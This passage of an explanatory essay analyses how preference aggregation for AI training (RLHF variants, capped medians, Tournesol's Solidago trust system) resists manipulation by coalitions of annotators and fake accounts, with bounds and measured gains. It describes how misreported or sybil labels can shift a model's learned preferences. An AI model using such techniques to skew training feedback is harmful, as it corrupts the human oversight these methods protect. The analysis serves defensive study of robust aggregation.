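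They also consider guaranteeing every participant a minimum level of welfare. This protects minorities, but it gives a saboteur a great deal of power. Suppose the guarantee is that nobody does worse than with a model that picks responses at random. One fake account could report exactly the opposite of the honest participants' average preference. Keeping that account at or above its minimum would hold the honest average at or below the random model's level, so the coalition threshold would be one. (The guarantee is a welfare constraint, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't present it as a defence against false reports.)

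*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to give proportional answers without knowing who supplied which label. For each response, the method finds the lowest share of comparisons it wins against any single rival. The share of people who rank a response first can't exceed this number, because those people would choose it over every rival. The method then gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest share. With two responses, the probabilities match the annotators' split exactly. With more, they still change gradually as labels change, so a coalition of √n annotators shifts them by only about 1/√n.

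The true shares of first choices can't be recovered from pooled comparisons. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The method gives each response a third in both cases, although B is nobody's first choice in the first case and A is nobody's first choice in the second. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method using only such data can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its proportional share. With 20 responses, that is a tenth of its proportional share, which is weak protection for a minority.

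The guarantee against manipulation is also loose. If a share w of the population ranks a response first, that group can misreport to raise the response's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, or 55% for a tenth of the population. A tighter version uses the response's lowest share of wins. If that is 30%, the same tenth can raise the probability to at most 25%. The method counts a thousand labels from one person the same as a thousand people's labels, so fake accounts again gain influence in proportion to the labels they supply.

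Measured gains were much smaller than the bounds. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and let one group at a time misreport. On average, the group raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF with no penalty for leaving the base model, and by 0.09 points under a slightly sharpened version of Kim and colleagues' method. The fully proportional version chose less popular films, which beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. Making the probabilities sharper closes that gap, but at the extreme the rule becomes deterministic again and the near-tie problem returns. The paper's language-model tests measured popularity and proportionality but not manipulation.

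### Capped influence and fake accounts

A median offers little protection on questions with few honest labels, which include many of the most exposed ones. If nobody else has scored a response, one account sets its median score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that removing any one voter change each score by at most a fixed amount L, so that F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. Neither the ordinary mean nor the ordinary median meets this requirement.

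One rule that does is a median with a pull towards zero. It chooses the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

where xᵢ is the score from voter i. At the minimum, z/L equals the number of voters above z minus the number below, so each voter can shift z by at most L. With L = 0.1, ten accounts that all give an otherwise unscored response a 5 can raise it only to 1.

The cap limits how far a score moves, but two responses can still switch order. If the developer applies this rule to annotators' reward gaps, the result is positive exactly when more gaps are positive than negative, so the threshold on an even split is the same as for the ordinary median. The cap matters more if behaviour depends on the size of the gap and the later tilt isn't strong enough to undo the cap's effect.

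Overcoming a tighter cap also takes a larger number of honest participants. Allouah and colleagues prove that their full algorithm recovers a unanimous set of preferences once enough people have scored each item. If L is 0.1 and the largest difference between items is five times the smallest, their formula requires more than 2,000 people per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the cap could weaken a small community's shared opinion along with the attackers'.

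*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses such caps on Tournesol, a public website where people compare YouTube videos by how widely they would recommend them. The system fits a generalised Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons, puts the users' scores on a common scale and combines them with a capped quantile. More than 10,000 active users have made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, so each video appears in about 11 comparisons on average.

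Tournesol uses the 20th percentile instead of the median, so that a video loved by half its raters and hated by the other half scores badly. Leaving the cap aside, this moves the near tie, much as a 55% requirement does. Suppose 15% of raters dislike a video. To give it a bad score, a coalition would have to add 70% more raters under the median, but only about 6% more under the 20th percentile. The lower percentile protects minorities from videos they strongly object to, but it also makes it much easier for an organised group to block a video.

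Solidago also gives up equal treatment in order to deal with fake accounts. Users start with full trust if their email address is from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization's. They can vouch for others, and trust spreads through these vouches up to a maximum of 1 per person. With Tournesol's settings, one fully trusted user who turns malicious can add at most 4 units of trust in total across any number of fake accounts.

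For each video, the system gives accounts without trust a combined extra voting weight of up to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who compared it. If 50 fully trusted users have rated a video publicly, the untrusted accounts together have at most 7 votes, however many there are.

Seven is also about the square root of 50. With 10,000 trusted users, the allowance is 1,002 votes, about ten times the square root. A cap set as a fixed share of the honest vote is a strong defence when opinion is lopsided, but as participation grows, it allows far more untrusted votes than an evenly split question can withstand. If the developer instead kept the allowance below √n, untrusted accounts would together have less than 1% of the weight of 10,000 trusted users. Honest people without a recognised email address or a trusted friend would share that weight with every fake account.
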